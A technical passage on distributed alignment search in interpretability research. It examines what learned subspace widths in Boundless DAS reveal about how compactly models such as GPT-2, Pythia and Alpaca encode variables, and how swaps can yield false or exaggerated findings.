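A useful sweep starts at one dimension and roughly doubles the size each time, since the low end of the plateau may lie anywhere from one dimension to several hundred. It should continue until the score falls or the blocks fill the vector. The report should state the number of dimensions per variable, the total, and the representation width. Any useful block has to beat both the score with no swap and the score with the whole vector copied, neither of which requires training.

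Each size needs training runs with several seeds, and the spread of their scores matters as much as the best score. Sasaki and colleagues provide confidence intervals from resampling the test pairs, but these don't include the variation between training runs. Researchers should also choose the size on one set of pairs and report the final IIA on another, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be too high.

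Comparing training scores with held-out scores helps to explain a change.

| Pattern in the sweep | Likely explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores are low at small sizes and then level off | The block was too small for the variable | Try more sizes around the point where the curve levels off |
| Both scores fall at large sizes | The swap copies content that should survive, or training missed a good rotation | Start the larger run from the smaller run's rotation |
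| The training score holds but the held-out score falls | Overfitting | Train on more pairs |
| Only algorithms with several variables lose accuracy | The blocks compete for room | Align one variable at a time |
| Scores vary as much between seeds as between sizes | The sweep is too noisy to show an effect of size | Run more seeds |

To support a claim that one algorithm fits better than another, the report should rank them at every size and in every layer of interest. If the algorithms have different numbers of variables, it should compare them at equal dimensions per variable as well as at equal total dimensions. To support a claim about particular directions, it should also give the overlap between seeds at the smallest adequate size, and the overlap between the block of that size and the larger blocks.

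## What does a learned width say about how compactly a variable is encoded?

A learned width is at best an upper limit on the number of dimensions needed for a swap at one site. If Boundless DAS returns a block of 100 dimensions with a high IIA, 100 dimensions are enough, but ten or even one might be enough too. In GPT-2, for example, one fixed dimension did about as well as a learned block of roughly 114.

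### Four counts of dimensions

"How many dimensions encode this variable?" can mean several things, and we can use the four-coordinate network from the first section to distinguish them. Its hidden vector is $(v, u_1, u_2, c)$, it outputs $v$ XOR $c$, and the swap should copy only $v$. Suppose now that $u_1$ always equals $v$, but later layers still ignore $u_1$.

| Count | What it measures | Value in this network |
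|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient subspace | The smallest $k$ at which some rotation reaches the best IIA | 1 |
| Learned width | Where the boundary ends in one training run | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Readable dimensions | How many perpendicular directions let a probe predict the variable | 2 |
| Dimensions in use | How many directions affect the output at all | 2 |

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a variable from the hidden vector, without editing the network's run.

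The learned width can fall anywhere on the plateau from 1 to 3. If we add 96 more coordinates that later layers ignore, the plateau runs from 1 to 99, although neither $v$ nor the way the network uses it has changed.

Probes can count too many dimensions or too few. Here a probe can read $v$ from $u_1$, which plays no part in the computation. The network's answer is $v$ XOR $c$, and swapping $v$ and $c$ together transfers it perfectly, so two dimensions are enough. Yet no linear probe can predict the answer more than 75% of the time, because no straight line separates the two classes of an XOR.

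### How many dimensions a variable could need

Averaging the hidden vectors for each value of a variable gives one point per value. A yes/no variable has two points, connected by a single direction. With $N$ values, the differences between the points span at most $N - 1$ dimensions. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) uses the same limit for probes. A probe for $k$ answer options has rank at most $k - 1$ once the average over the options is subtracted.

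Values that follow a pattern need fewer dimensions. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle and so span only two dimensions, although seven points can span up to six.

Even unrelated values can fit into fewer than $N - 1$ dimensions, but with smaller margins between them. Suppose a model places 20 names evenly around a circle of radius one and picks the name whose direction best matches the hidden vector. It can still pick every name, but the right one scores only $1 - \cos 18^\circ \approx 0.05$ higher than its neighbours. In 19 dimensions the model can place all 20 equally far apart, which raises the margin to 1.05.

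A variable can also need more than $N - 1$ dimensions, because each value corresponds to many hidden vectors that vary with the context. If a model encoded "above the lower bound" along one direction for whole amounts and along another for amounts with cents, a reliable swap of this yes/no variable would take two dimensions. A learned width of 20 for a yes/no variable could therefore be correct, but we would want evidence that the other 19 dimensions contribute to the swap.

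### From the width to the encoding

The step from "the learned width is $w$" to "the model encodes the variable in $w$ dimensions" relies on four assumptions:

- Swapping the block changes the variable in the way the network itself would.
- No smaller block would do as well.
- The block carries the named variable and not other content from which later layers can work it out.
- Later layers read the variable in as many dimensions as earlier layers use to write it.

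A high IIA on new pairs, with the mask snapped, is evidence that the block is enough to change the answer, but weaker evidence that the network normally uses the block to produce the change. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared learned subspaces with a swap of the whole hidden vector, which involves no training. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole vector. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So if the whole vector moves the answer by 1 and the learned direction moves it by 3, the remaining directions must move it by −2. Training with cross-entropy favors directions with a large effect, so a block can be narrow because training found a direction that strongly affects the output, even if the network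 also keeps the variable elsewhere.

Nothing guarantees the second assumption, since even with a width penalty a run can end before it has removed every ignored dimension.

A block's width does not show whether the block encodes the named variable. For example, the width of BERT's entailment block reflected the identities of a pair of words, which take far more space to encode than a yes/no relation.

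The last assumption fails most clearly near the output. A language model chooses between "yes" and "no" by comparing two scores, and apart from a final normalisation, the difference between them is

$$z = (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})^{\top} h,$$

where $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ are the output layer's weights for the two words. This depends on $h$ in only one direction. A swap along that direction can set the answer even if earlier layers spread the evidence over hundreds of dimensions. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that with two possible answers, the gradients at this point share almost exactly one direction across all pairs. A one-dimensional result in the last layer is thus mostly a fact about the output layer.

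### One dimension and 114 dimensions in GPT-2

The closest thing to a direct test of minimality is in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), which defends DAS against its critics. They gave GPT-2 sentences in which two people go to a shop and one of them, whose name appears twice, gives something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. They looked for two variables, using both standard and Boundless DAS.

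| | Position of the repeated name | Name to output |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values | 2 | 20 |
| $N - 1$ | 1 | 19 |
| Fixed size in standard DAS | 1 | 20 |
| Learned width | 14.88%, about 114 dimensions | 46.87%, about 360 dimensions |
| IIA of Boundless DAS | comparable to standard DAS | better than standard DAS |

The learned widths come from the output of the attention heads, in layer 8 for the position and layer 9 for the name. The output in each layer has 768 coordinates.

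For the position of the name, the learned block has 114 dimensions (14.88%), although a one-dimensional block transfers the variable about as well. The width penalty should have prevented this. With $\lambda = 2$, it adds 0.30 to the loss for the learned block and 0.003 for a one-dimensional block. If the two had the same cross-entropy, the one-dimensional block would have a clearly lower total loss, but training didn't find it. Similar IIA doesn't guarantee equal cross-entropy, so some of the extra width may have helped. Still, it is hard to see how a yes/no variable could use all 114 dimensions.

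The result for the name is more ambiguous. Using more than 20 dimensions helped, which could mean that the model represents each name differently in different sentences, or that training finds a good rotation more easily when the block is wide. The boundary barely moved, from 50% to 46.87%, so it may have reached a balance early or may not have finished moving. Runs of standard DAS at 40, 80 and 160 dimensions would help to distinguish these possibilities.

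The extra dimensions also changed where GPT-2 appeared to keep the position variable. With one dimension, the learned weights were concentrated on the attention heads that mattered most when Wu and colleagues left heads out one at a time. With Boundless DAS, the contrast between heads was much weaker, and they conclude that it learns a much more distributed subspace. Both methods searched for the same variable in the same place, so a reader who saw only the Boundless DAS result would have thought the variable was more spread out than it needs to be.

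### The widths in five Pythia models

Bayat Makou and colleagues report learned widths for five Pythia models of different sizes, the most detailed set of such widths so far. In their copying task, the model sees a sequence like A B C D, some unrelated tokens and then A B C again, and should output D. The researchers drew tokens from different frequency bands in the models' training text to test whether the models use different computations for rare and common tokens. They found no reliable evidence of a difference.

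They trained Boundless DAS on pairs with one low-frequency and one high-frequency input, in both directions. In each model, they used the layer where swapping the whole vector worked best, and trained for 500 steps with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$. The learned matrix had only 128 rows, so training produced 128 perpendicular candidate directions, and the boundary set how many of them to swap.

| Model | Coordinates | Layer (counting from 0) | Width, low to high | Width, high to low | Share of vector, low to high |
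|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 5 of 6 | 29 | 32 | 5.7% |
| Pythia-160m | 768 | 11 of 12 | 19 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Pythia-410m | 1,024 | 23 of 24 | 16 | 20 | 1.6% |
| Pythia-1b | 2,048 | 13 of 16 | 13 | 12 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2,048 | 21 of 24 | 12 | 14 | 0.6% |

IIA was 1.0 in every model and both directions. Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret the falling widths as compression, with larger models using fewer dimensions to represent the band.

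The share of the vector falls about tenfold, but the number of dimensions falls only by a factor of 2.4. The researchers point out that the rest of the drop comes from the larger models' longer vectors. If every model had used 19 dimensions, the share would still have fallen from 3.7% to 0.9%. The number of dimensions is the better measure of how much room a variable needs, since the share mainly measures how much of the vector remains for other content.

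The limit of 128 candidates didn't cut the counts short, because no run came near it. It did cap the share, at 25% in Pythia-70m and 6.25% in the two largest models. It also left far fewer idle directions for training to remove than a search over all 2,048 would have.

The models had the same penalty and the same number of candidates, so the penalty per dimension was constant and can't by itself explain the falling count. The depth of the chosen layer might explain part of it. The chosen layer is the last one in the three smaller models, while two more layers follow it in the two larger ones. Depth doesn't account for the drop from 29 to 16 dimensions, which happens among the three smaller models, but the further drop to 12 or 13 coincides with the change in depth.

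### Which variable did the Pythia swaps copy?

Bayat Makou and colleagues call the variable "band identity". If it only distinguishes low from high frequency, it has two values and one dimension could be enough to encode it, so widths of 12 to 32 look large.

However, the copying task has no step at which the band changes the answer, since the model should output D whether D is rare or common. The researchers' swaps of the whole vector support this: success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Probes can partly read the band from the hidden states, where information about it peaks at about 0.7 to 1.2 bits, but there is no sign that the copying depends on it.

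An interchange intervention needs a predicted change in the output, but the appendix on the Boundless DAS runs doesn't state what counted as a hit. In the swaps of the whole vector, a hit meant that the model output the source's target token. If the same rule applied to Boundless DAS, the block had to carry the identity of a token, which can have a great many values, so 12 to 32 dimensions would be a compact code for it. If the variable was yes/no instead, the same widths could be evidence of a wasteful block.

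In Pythia-70m, swapping the whole last-layer vector gave an IIA of only 0.47, while the learned block of about 30 dimensions scored 1.0. A whole-vector swap at the last layer and last token reproduces the model's output on the source, including its mistakes, and this small model makes many. If both scores used the same rule and similar pairs, the learned block corrected errors that the network makes by itself. Its width would then partly reflect what training the alignment added. In the four larger models, the whole-vector swap scored between 0.96 and 0.99, which leaves little for training to add. This difference could explain part of the drop in width from Pythia-70m to the larger models.

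### Why the Alpaca and Pythia widths don't compare

The Pythia and Alpaca widths do not follow a single trend across model sizes. The Pythia counts fall as the models grow. Extending that trend to Alpaca, which has seven billion parameters, would give a width of about 12 dimensions or fewer, but Wu and colleagues report 5–10%, or 205 to 410 dimensions.

The Alpaca and Pythia experiments couldn't have given the same width, because even the low end of the Alpaca range is above the 128 candidates in the Pythia runs. The Alpaca figure also pools runs for several algorithms and sites, while each Pythia figure comes from one selected layer. The variables differ too, since the Alpaca variable is the result of comparing an amount with a bound, while the Pythia task only copies a token.

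To find out whether larger models encode a variable more compactly, researchers would need to align the same variable on the same task in every model, at a comparable depth, with the same number of candidates and the same penalty per dimension. The Pythia study meets most of these conditions across its five models. The Alpaca study isn't part of that comparison.

### Dimensions for one variable and for everything

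A small width for one variable gives little information about how much of the hidden vector a model uses overall. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) estimate that layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B uses about 1,990 of its 2,304 dimensions (86%) on generic text.

Their definition starts from $J(x)$, the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the hidden vector on input $x$. Averaging $J(x)^{\top}J(x)$ over many inputs gives a matrix whose eigenvalues measure how strongly the output responds to a small push along each of $d$ perpendicular directions. If $\bar\lambda_i$ are these eigenvalues, scaled to add up to one, the causal dimensionality is

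$$\kappa = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar\lambda_i \ln \bar\lambda_i\Big).$$

Ten equally strong directions give $\kappa = 10$. Two directions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4, so weak directions count for less than strong ones.

Computing this exactly would take about 2,300 backward passes per input, so Sarkar and Deka estimated it with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They counted the features whose estimated effect on the output exceeded a threshold. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to about one million features, the count rose from 328 to 1,427, and a fitted curve levels off at 1,990.

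This is a rough figure. Sarkar and Deka fitted a two-parameter curve to four points, and they call the result an order-of-magnitude estimate. Its 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, well past the 2,304 dimensions that exist. The estimate also depends on the threshold, which they set so that exactly 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary would pass. Another summary of the same scores, the participation ratio, gives more weight to the strongest features and comes to about 280.

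Even the lower figures don't conflict with a width of 12, because a direction counts towards $\kappa$ if pushing along it changes any output score on any of the texts, whereas a DAS block has to change one variable's effect on one task. Sarkar and Deka expect far smaller numbers for single tasks and cite earlier work that found about 50 to 100 active features per task. They treat $\kappa$ as an upper limit on the number of directions that many tasks use in total.

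The four-coordinate network never used its ignored dimensions, $u_1$ and $u_2$. But if Gemma uses most of its dimensions for one text or another, a dimension that doesn't affect its answer to a price question probably matters for other text. A learned block can therefore include dimensions that encode other variables but don't affect the answers to the training prompts.

If each variable had its own block of 5–10% of the vector's dimensions, perpendicular to all the others, 10 to 20 variables would fill the vector. A language model presumably encodes many more than that, so either the blocks overlap or they are wider than necessary.

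### Repeated runs and several penalties

The simplest check is to run Boundless DAS with several seeds at the same site. Each run that reaches a high IIA on new pairs gives an upper limit on the width needed, so the smallest width among them is the most informative, and the average has no special meaning. Closely matching widths don't prove that the block is minimal, because all the runs may have stopped early in the same way.

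No published study appears to report learned widths for several seeds at one site. The closest evidence is from the Pythia experiment, which has two widths for each model, one before and one after swapping base and source. The swap should leave the useful subspace roughly the same, and the two widths differ by one to four dimensions. On that evidence, the gap between Pythia-70m and Pythia-1.4b is larger than the variation between runs, but the gap between Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b is not.

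Varying the penalty weight $\lambda$ shows whether the variable has a definite size. Suppose that in a vector of 4,096 dimensions, the first two dimensions each lower the cross-entropy by 0.3 and the rest have no effect. The best width is then 2 for $\lambda = 1$, 10 and 100. Now suppose that the first dimension lowers it by 0.5 and each further one by a fifth as much as the one before, so 0.1, 0.02, 0.004 and so on. The best width is then 5 at $\lambda = 1$, 4 at $\lambda = 10$ and 2 at $\lambda = 100$. For this second variable, a width has no clear meaning unless $\lambda$ is reported with it. Finding the same width over a hundredfold range of $\lambda$ is much better evidence that the width is a property of the model. Since training often misses the best width, this check also needs several seeds for each value of $\lambda$.

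### Trying a smaller block

The most direct way to test whether a smaller block would be enough is to train a smaller one. After a run that ends at 300 dimensions, standard DAS can search inside that block for a subspace of 290 dimensions, then 150, 75 and so on down to one. This takes little compute because the new rotation acts only within the block, so its matrix has $300^2 = 90{,}000$ entries, compared with 16.8 million for a rotation of the full vector.

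A success at a smaller size proves that the learned width was larger than necessary. A failure is less conclusive because training may have missed a good rotation, so the failure should hold across several seeds. Testing just below the learned width is also useful, but it can't replace testing much smaller sizes. In GPT-2, a check at 110 dimensions would have shown only that 114 was slightly too many.

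The GPT-2 study compared a learned width with a much smaller fixed one, and the result was evidence against treating the learned width as the size of the variable's encoding. *Beyond the Readout* compared fixed sizes and found that 16 dimensions fell short in two of four conditions, while 22 passed in all four. For the Pythia models, runs at 1, 3 and 6 dimensions would show whether 12 is close to the minimum.

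### Comparing the subspaces

The overlap measure from the previous section shows whether runs that learn the same width also learn the same directions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses the same measure and points out that it doesn't depend on the axes chosen inside each block.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) compared DAS subspaces for cyclic concepts in Llama using a related measure, the average cosine of the angles between the best-matching directions of two subspaces. Subspaces for the output concept in different tasks overlapped far more than random 16-dimensional ones, especially around layers 16 to 20. The overlap measure instead averages the squared cosines. For random 16-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, the average cosine is about 0.05 and the average squared cosine about 0.004, so a value of 0.05 would be at about chance level for the first measure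 and more than ten times chance level for the second.

Individual directions can vary between runs even when the subspace is stable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found this in sparse autoencoders, where many features rarely reappeared under a new seed, but the subspaces they spanned did. The finding may not carry over to DAS, which has a different training objective, but it is a reason to compare whole blocks rather than individual axes.

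When blocks are wide, ignored dimensions can hide real agreement between runs. Averaging the projections from several runs can reveal it, because a direction that every run includes has an eigenvalue of one in the average. Suppose five runs each find a perfect 200-dimensional block in the earlier example with one useful direction and 3,995 idle ones. If each run fills its block with random idle directions, none of these reaches an eigenvalue much above 0.4, so the useful direction stands out. The number of eigenvalues near one is then a better estimate of the variable's size than any single block's width. Real runs may share some idle directions, for example because they start from the same rotation, so the estimate should be checked by swapping only the shared directions.

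Blocks can also be compared by how they affect the model's answers. Trinley and colleagues trained Boundless DAS for three ways in which a model might choose a pronoun, froze the rotations and tested each one on data built to isolate the others. In Gemma-2-9B, the rotation for repeating the most recent pronoun scored 0.99 on the data that isolate this behavior, while the other two scored 0.26 and 0.14. The rotations for the pronoun given in the text and for the stereotypical pronoun behaved much more alike across the models, and they treat these two as one overlapping subspace. Dimensions that never affect the answer don't affect the scores, so this test can show that two wide blocks carry the same content even when their geometric overlap is close to chance.

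## Does a larger subspace make false findings more likely?

A larger subspace makes some false findings more likely, but others need only one dimension, so a small learned width doesn't rule them out. A false finding is a high IIA at a location that the network doesn't use for the variable when it processes ordinary inputs. This can happen because DAS trains the swap to produce the predicted output, and training may succeed through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

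### How many numbers training can choose

The earlier comparison of block sizes in GPT-2 used $k(d-k)$ as the number of independent choices in a subspace. To derive it, start with the $kd$ coordinates of the subspace's $k$ axes. The axes must be perpendicular and have length one, which fixes $k(k+1)/2$ of these numbers. Turning the axes within the block doesn't change the swap, so another $k(k-1)/2$ make no difference. This leaves

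$$kd - \frac{k(k+1)}{2} - \frac{k(k-1)}{2} = k(d-k)$$

numbers for training to choose. The table gives the count for Alpaca, where $d = 4{,}096$, and compares it with the 20,000 training examples that Wu and colleagues used.

| Subspace size $k$ | Free numbers | Free numbers per training example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,095 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 81,520 | 4 |
| 300 | 1,138,800 | 57 |
| 2,048 | 4,194,304 | 210 |
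| 4,096 | 0 | 0 |

Each example supplies only one answer, "yes" or "no", so a block of 300 dimensions leaves much more room for overfitting than a single direction. But the number of free parameters needed to specify the subspace doesn't measure how much a swap can change. For a 4,096-dimensional vector, that number is the same for 3,796 dimensions as for 300, and it is zero when the swap copies the whole vector.

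### What extra dimensions can add

The swap moves the base vector by $P\Delta$, where $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ is the difference between source and base and $P$ is the projection onto the block. The remainder, $\Delta - P\Delta$, is perpendicular to this movement. By Thales' theorem, which Tanyel and Ayvaz use in their proofs, the edited vector therefore lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the base to the source. This is true for a subspace of any size, and a single direction, suitably chosen, can reach any point on the sphere. So for one pair, a 300-dimensional subspace can't produce an edited vector that a one-dimensional subspace couldn't. Extra dimensions can help only when the same subspace has to work for many pairs.

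Sometimes they don't help even then. Suppose the answer depends on the hidden vector only through one score, $w^{\top}h$, as the choice between "yes" and "no" nearly does just before the output. Let $v = Pw$ be the part of $w$ that lies inside the block. Swapping the block changes the score by $w^{\top}P\Delta = v^{\top}\Delta$. If we instead swap only the direction $u = v/\lVert v \rVert$, the score changes by

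$$(w^{\top}u)(u^{\top}\Delta) = \frac{(w^{\top}v)(v^{\top}\Delta)}{\lVert v \rVert^2} = v^{\top}\Delta,$$

because $w^{\top}v = \lVert v \rVert^2$. The two swaps have the same effect on every pair. In this setting, anything a 300-dimensional block achieves, honestly or not, some single direction achieves too.

The equivalence no longer holds when a task has many possible answers, because each pair of answers has its own score direction and a single $u$ generally can't work for all of them. It can also fail when later layers respond nonlinearly to the edited vector. In those cases a larger block can produce outputs that no single direction could.

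### A false route in one dimension

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, described how a swap can succeed through a path that the network doesn't normally use. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, the swapped direction combines a disconnected part, which changes with the input but doesn't affect the output, and a dormant part, which affects the output but doesn't change with the input.

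Their toy network maps its input $x$ to three coordinates, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The input reaches the output only through $h_3$, because $h_1$ is disconnected from the output and $h_2$ is dormant, staying at 0 for every input. If $x$ is 0 on the base and 1 on the source, a successful swap should change the output from 0 to 1.

| What the swap copies | Edited vector | Output |
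|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $h_2$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ together | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| the whole vector | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |

The halfway swap gives the right output even though it leaves $h_3$, the only coordinate the network normally uses to produce its output, at its base value. Because the swapped direction combines $h_1$ and $h_2$, the change in $h_1$ also changes $h_2$, which then determines the output. Since the network is linear, the swap gives the right output for every pair of inputs.

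A width penalty can't distinguish between the two successful one-dimensional swaps, since both have $k = 1$. Widening the block to include all of $h_1$ and $h_2$ removes the false route, because $h_2$ then keeps its usual value of 0. But in a larger network, a wide block can preserve the false route if its other dimensions are idle directions. We therefore can't tell from the block's size whether the route is real.

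Makelov, Lange and Nanda also found the pattern in a trained model, on the name-completion task that the previous section described for GPT-2. Swapping one direction in an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, reduced the gap between the two names' scores by 46.7%, while swapping the whole MLP state increased it by 8%. They consider the residual stream, the main hidden vector passed from layer to layer, less prone to the problem, and Boundless DAS usually works on this vector. However, Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that swapping even the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful reduced the gap by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% from swapping the whole vector.

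In their 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues dispute that such effects are illusions. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, they argue that the effects can still be meaningful, and that well-supported cases would be "evidence of latent causal structure". For example, the toy network does have a connection from $h_2$ to the output, although no input uses it.

Much of the disagreement is about what a successful swap should establish. The halfway swap is good evidence that the network can produce the answer when something sets $h_2$, but it is no evidence that the network normally computes its answers this way. The conclusion that Alpaca checks an amount against two bounds is about how it normally answers, so it would be undermined if the swap worked through a route the network doesn't normally use, whatever the width of the block.

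### Hidden vectors that no input produces

The halfway swap sets $h_2$ to 0.5, a value it never has on a real input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies such departures from the usual distribution more generally, and shows that mixing two natural vectors can easily produce an unnatural one. If the natural vectors fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Among convex regions, only boxes aligned with the axes avoid this problem for every choice of coordinates. In a $d$-dimensional ball, the mixed vector can also be up to $1.41r$ from the centre, whether 1 coordinate or as many as $d - 1$ come from one of the vectors.

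Grant and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by comparing edited and natural vectors in the Boundless DAS setup for Alpaca. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points of one sample must move to match another. Edited vectors were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. They also found a shift in vectors reconstructed by sparse autoencoders and in swaps based on average differences.

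A shift in directions that later layers ignore does not harm a claim about the output. Idle dimensions in a wide block can therefore change the vector a great deal without making the finding false. A shift is dangerous when it activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units, in which natural members of class A activate only the first or the second unit. Adding the average difference between the classes, again a single direction, to one member of class B also gives the answer "A", but only by activating the third unit. In an extended version, the same edit gives "A" in some contexts and an unrelated answer, "C", in others.

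A larger block could still make dangerous shifts more common. A swap takes $k$ coordinates from the source and $d - k$ from the base, creating $k(d-k)$ pairs of coordinates whose values come from different inputs. This is the same number as before, 4,095 at $k = 1$ and 1.14 million at $k = 300$. Many of these pairs may be unrelated or idle, so the count is only a reason to suspect that size matters. Grant and colleagues didn't vary the width of the Alpaca block, so their experiments don't settle the question.

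The researchers added a training loss that pulls each edited vector towards natural vectors with the intended values of the variables. When given a small weight, this loss reduced the shift in the Alpaca setup without lowering IIA. In a separate synthetic task, they trained 30 alignments on some classes and tested them on others. Alignments with a larger shift transferred less well, and the shift accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA. But the researchers caution that a smaller shift doesn't rule out an active hidden path.

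### Training on a network that can't do the task

A search flexible enough to fit any answers should succeed even in a network with random weights. Wu and colleagues tested this by running Boundless DAS on the first layer of an untrained LLaMA-7B, which has the same architecture as Alpaca but gets almost none of the price questions right. After the search was trained, IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token, while always giving the most common answer would score 66%.

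The best score is only three points above this baseline. With 1,000 test examples, as in the main experiment, the standard error would be 1.5 points, and the best of many tokens would often score two standard errors, or three points, too high by chance. At tokens that scored near the baseline, the swap made "yes" or "no" likely but didn't distinguish between them. The researchers were also able to train a swap that made the unrelated words "dog" and "give" likely.

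Training therefore made the network give an output it wouldn't otherwise give, but didn't make it follow the algorithm. The 69% score is only three points above the 66% it should be compared with, though a researcher who compared it with the unedited score of nearly zero would see a large effect. IIA also dropped to 0% on all the robustness checks, which changed the inputs or instructions, and on a second untrained LLaMA with different random weights. Wu and colleagues conclude that the structure they found arose by chance, and expect larger models to be more prone to this.

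The control doesn't isolate the role of subspace size, because Wu and colleagues don't report the learned widths and didn't repeat the test with one dimension. A single direction can also have some effect in an untrained network. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite CausalGym, a benchmark in which DAS with one direction had effects at every token position in newly initialised models.

The type of map affects the risk of false findings far more than the number of dimensions does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function. It proves that such a function can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs have different hidden vectors and that some hidden vector produces each possible output. A flexible enough function can give each input's vector a code that contains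 the variable's value. After the swap, its inverse can turn the new code into a vector that produces the predicted answer, so the function carries out the algorithm and the network contributes little.

Sutter and colleagues came close to this in practice with trained functions. Using nonlinear maps, they reached 100% IIA on the name-completion task in randomly initialised language models. They also aligned the task with the smallest Pythia models, which can't solve it. As a model's own training progressed, a simpler map was enough to reach a perfect score.

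A map restricted to rotations can't act as this kind of lookup table. A rotation preserves distances, so the edited vector has to stay on the sphere whose diameter runs from base to source. The same subspace also has to work for every pair. Sutter and colleagues state that their triviality result doesn't arise with linear maps. But they also observed, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note, that linear maps sometimes score above the network's own accuracy, and they suggest that such maps may partly learn the task themselves.

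### How the loss exaggerates an effect

Cross-entropy favors directions with a large effect. Suppose the network assigns the correct answer a probability of 90% on the source. A swap that reproduces that probability has a cross-entropy of 0.105, while one that raises it to 99% has a cross-entropy of 0.010. If the second kind of swap exists, gradient descent will tend to find it.

Whether it exists depends on the angle $\theta$ between the direction that determines the answer, $w$, and the average change from base to source. When all pairs share one answer direction, Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the strongest single direction lies halfway between the two. To a first approximation,

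$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole vector}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

The ratio is 1 at 0 degrees and 1.5 at 60 degrees. The median angle in their tasks with two answers was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of 3.3. At 90 degrees, as in a dormant route, the whole vector has no effect but the halfway direction still does.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this account just before the output in 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks. They trained one-dimensional DAS with different losses from the same starting directions. With cross-entropy, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole vector in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole vector's. With a squared-error loss whose target was the whole vector's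 effect on each pair, the learned direction's effect was typically within about 3% of the target. Since only the loss differed, the excess comes mainly from the loss.

They then trained blocks of 2 to 64 dimensions at the same place. When all pairs share one answer direction, the theory predicts that the largest effect is the same at every size below $d$. The excess persisted in larger blocks, and only three of the comparable cases with an excess at one dimension lost statistical significance at a larger size. Using a small block therefore does not prevent an exaggerated effect.

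Subspace size did matter in a task with twenty possible names. No single direction had a larger effect than the whole vector in any model, but with 16 or more dimensions, DAS found a subspace that did in every case. For the other tasks with more than two answers, the theory predicted that the excess over the whole vector's effect would grow with the number of dimensions, but this growth didn't carry over to new pairs.

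Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only single directions inside the network, where researchers usually apply Boundless DAS. In six models with up to one billion parameters, swapping the learned direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, swapping the direction changed the output even though swapping the whole vector had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

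Many of them depended on attention, the mechanism by which one token's computation draws on other tokens. A learned direction can make the final token attend more to the edited one. Holding attention fixed removed 75% of the total effect at those 4,300 sites. An edit just before the output can't act through attention, so the results for larger blocks there may not apply inside the network.

IIA can also reflect the excess. At 8,800 of the 16,489 sites, the learned direction had significantly higher accuracy than copying the whole vector. This comparison is fair because the predicted answer in these tasks is always the source's own answer. In the price task, the algorithm may predict an answer that neither input gives. Copying the whole vector is then expected to fail, so a DAS score above the whole-vector score wouldn't be suspicious.

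### What a narrower block would prevent

A smaller learned width should reduce false findings that depend on having many dimensions. Going from 300 to 20 dimensions cuts the number of free parameters by a factor of 14, which matters most when there are few training pairs or many possible answers. A narrower block also has less room for other content, such as the word identities in BERT's entailment block. It may also shift the hidden vector less, but this still needs to be tested.

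Testing on new pairs already reveals much of the accidental fitting, at any width. It is less useful for detecting an exaggerated effect, because the exaggeration is usually the same on new pairs. In the two-name version of the name task, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested on sentence templates that weren't used in training, and the learned direction still had a larger effect than the whole vector in all 13 cases.

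The width penalty doesn't discourage dormant routes or exaggerated effects, and it can favor them. Suppose a faithful block needs 20 of Alpaca's dimensions and reproduces the network's 90% probability, while a single misleading direction reaches 99%. With the tutorial's penalty, the faithful block has a total loss of 0.105 + 0.005 = 0.110, compared with about 0.010 for the misleading direction. Training would therefore select the misleading direction, and its width of one would look like evidence of a compact encoding.

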